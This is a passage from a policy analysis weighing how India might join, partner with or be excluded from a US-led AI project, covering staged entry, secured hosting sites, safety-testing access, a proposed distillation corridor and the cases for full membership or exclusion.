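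**Staged entry** has worked between India and the United States before. In January 2004 they began the Next Steps in Strategic Partnership programme, in which the United States eased controls on civilian space and nuclear technology as India tightened its export rules. They completed it in July 2005 and announced the plan for a nuclear deal the same month. In the AI project, India could start with guaranteed access, then send vetted staff, and later host a secured site.

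Each step would need a published test, such as passing a simulated attack by outside experts. India would also have to stop its companies from reselling restricted chips to Russia. ORF America's *How to Rebuild the U.S.-India Relationship Through TRUST* proposes that the two countries harmonise their export controls, which would help with this. India risks changing its laws and then waiting years, so the agreement should set deadlines for American decisions too.

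A secured site in India would protect the country from a cut-off only if the United States could not switch the model off at once. The site could use the renewable certificates that Belfield discusses for AI chips. If each certificate lasted a year, a sealed Indian cluster could keep running for up to a year after Washington stopped renewing them, giving India time to switch to another model. But the United States could not quickly stop a dangerous use of the cluster either, so the site should probably run only older or less capable models.

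Safety work can bring early access to new models. When Chaudhuri wrote in May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body with access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested for dangerous abilities. An Indian institute with good testers could ask for similar treatment, but India would first have to spend much more than the roughly $2 million its AI mission originally budgeted for safe and trusted AI. This arrangement would do little for Indian banks and hospitals unless users outside the institute were also guaranteed access.

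Thakker at CSIS proposes a "distillation corridor", a plan to train small models on the answers of larger American ones. Thakker sees the spread of Chinese open-weight models in developing countries as a problem for both Washington and New Delhi.

Five million answers of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) would cost $125,000 at $25 per million tokens, so permission would be a bigger obstacle than money. The leading American companies generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing ones. Washington is also wary of the technique. In September 2026, the month Thakker's proposal appeared, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematically exploiting American models to train their own, according to Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* (2026).

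A licence could reduce the danger by limiting questions to subjects such as farming, health and education, and by requiring the American company to check the answers before releasing them. If India published the small model's weights, Chinese developers could use them too, but they would learn little they could not get from their own models. India could keep every published model but would need new permission to improve the next one, so the corridor would be a good early project but a poor substitute for guaranteed access.

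### The case for full membership

The best argument for giving India a vote is that the rivalry with China will last for decades. Rhodium Group argues that no single rich democracy can match China's combination of production capacity and market size, and that India may be the largest available source of both. If India helped to govern the project, its leaders would have more reason to defend it at home and invest in the factories it needed, and would find it harder to leave. Lalwani (2026) argues in *As Rubio Lands in India, the U.S.-India Relationship Is Stronger* that the relationship is fundamentally sturdy despite public disputes over trade and immigration.

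But much of India's industrial strength is still potential, so the United States would have to share power now in return for factories that might come later. India's record also suggests that it would settle for less than a vote. Full membership for India would be especially awkward in Belfield's partnership, where Britain and Japan would have no binding vote. The case for full membership would be stronger if India controlled something the project could not easily replace, as the Netherlands does with chip-making machines.

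### The case for exclusion

The first argument for leaving India out is that the United States can already buy most of what India offers. Membership would add another government with its own courts, defence ties to Russia and view of American sanctions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *India After the Liberal Order* (2026) points out that India has been sceptical of the US-led international order since independence. On this view, India should remain an ordinary customer that Washington can cut off.

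These are good reasons to keep the weights and the main decisions out of Indian hands, but weak reasons to refuse India guaranteed access. An Indian bank that uses a model hosted in Texas cannot copy its weights, and the operator can close the account if someone misuses it. The same Council on Foreign Relations report observes that the United States now seems keen to abandon the order it once championed, so India's scepticism of that order is less unusual than it used to be.

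Excluding India would also have drawbacks for the United States. Chaudhuri expects that if Indians cannot use the best American models, New Delhi will make its market harder to enter and look for alternatives. The threat is limited for now, because Indians spend little on AI and the Chinese alternatives are also risky. It would grow as American companies put more data centres in India, where the government could withdraw the tax holiday or hold up permits.
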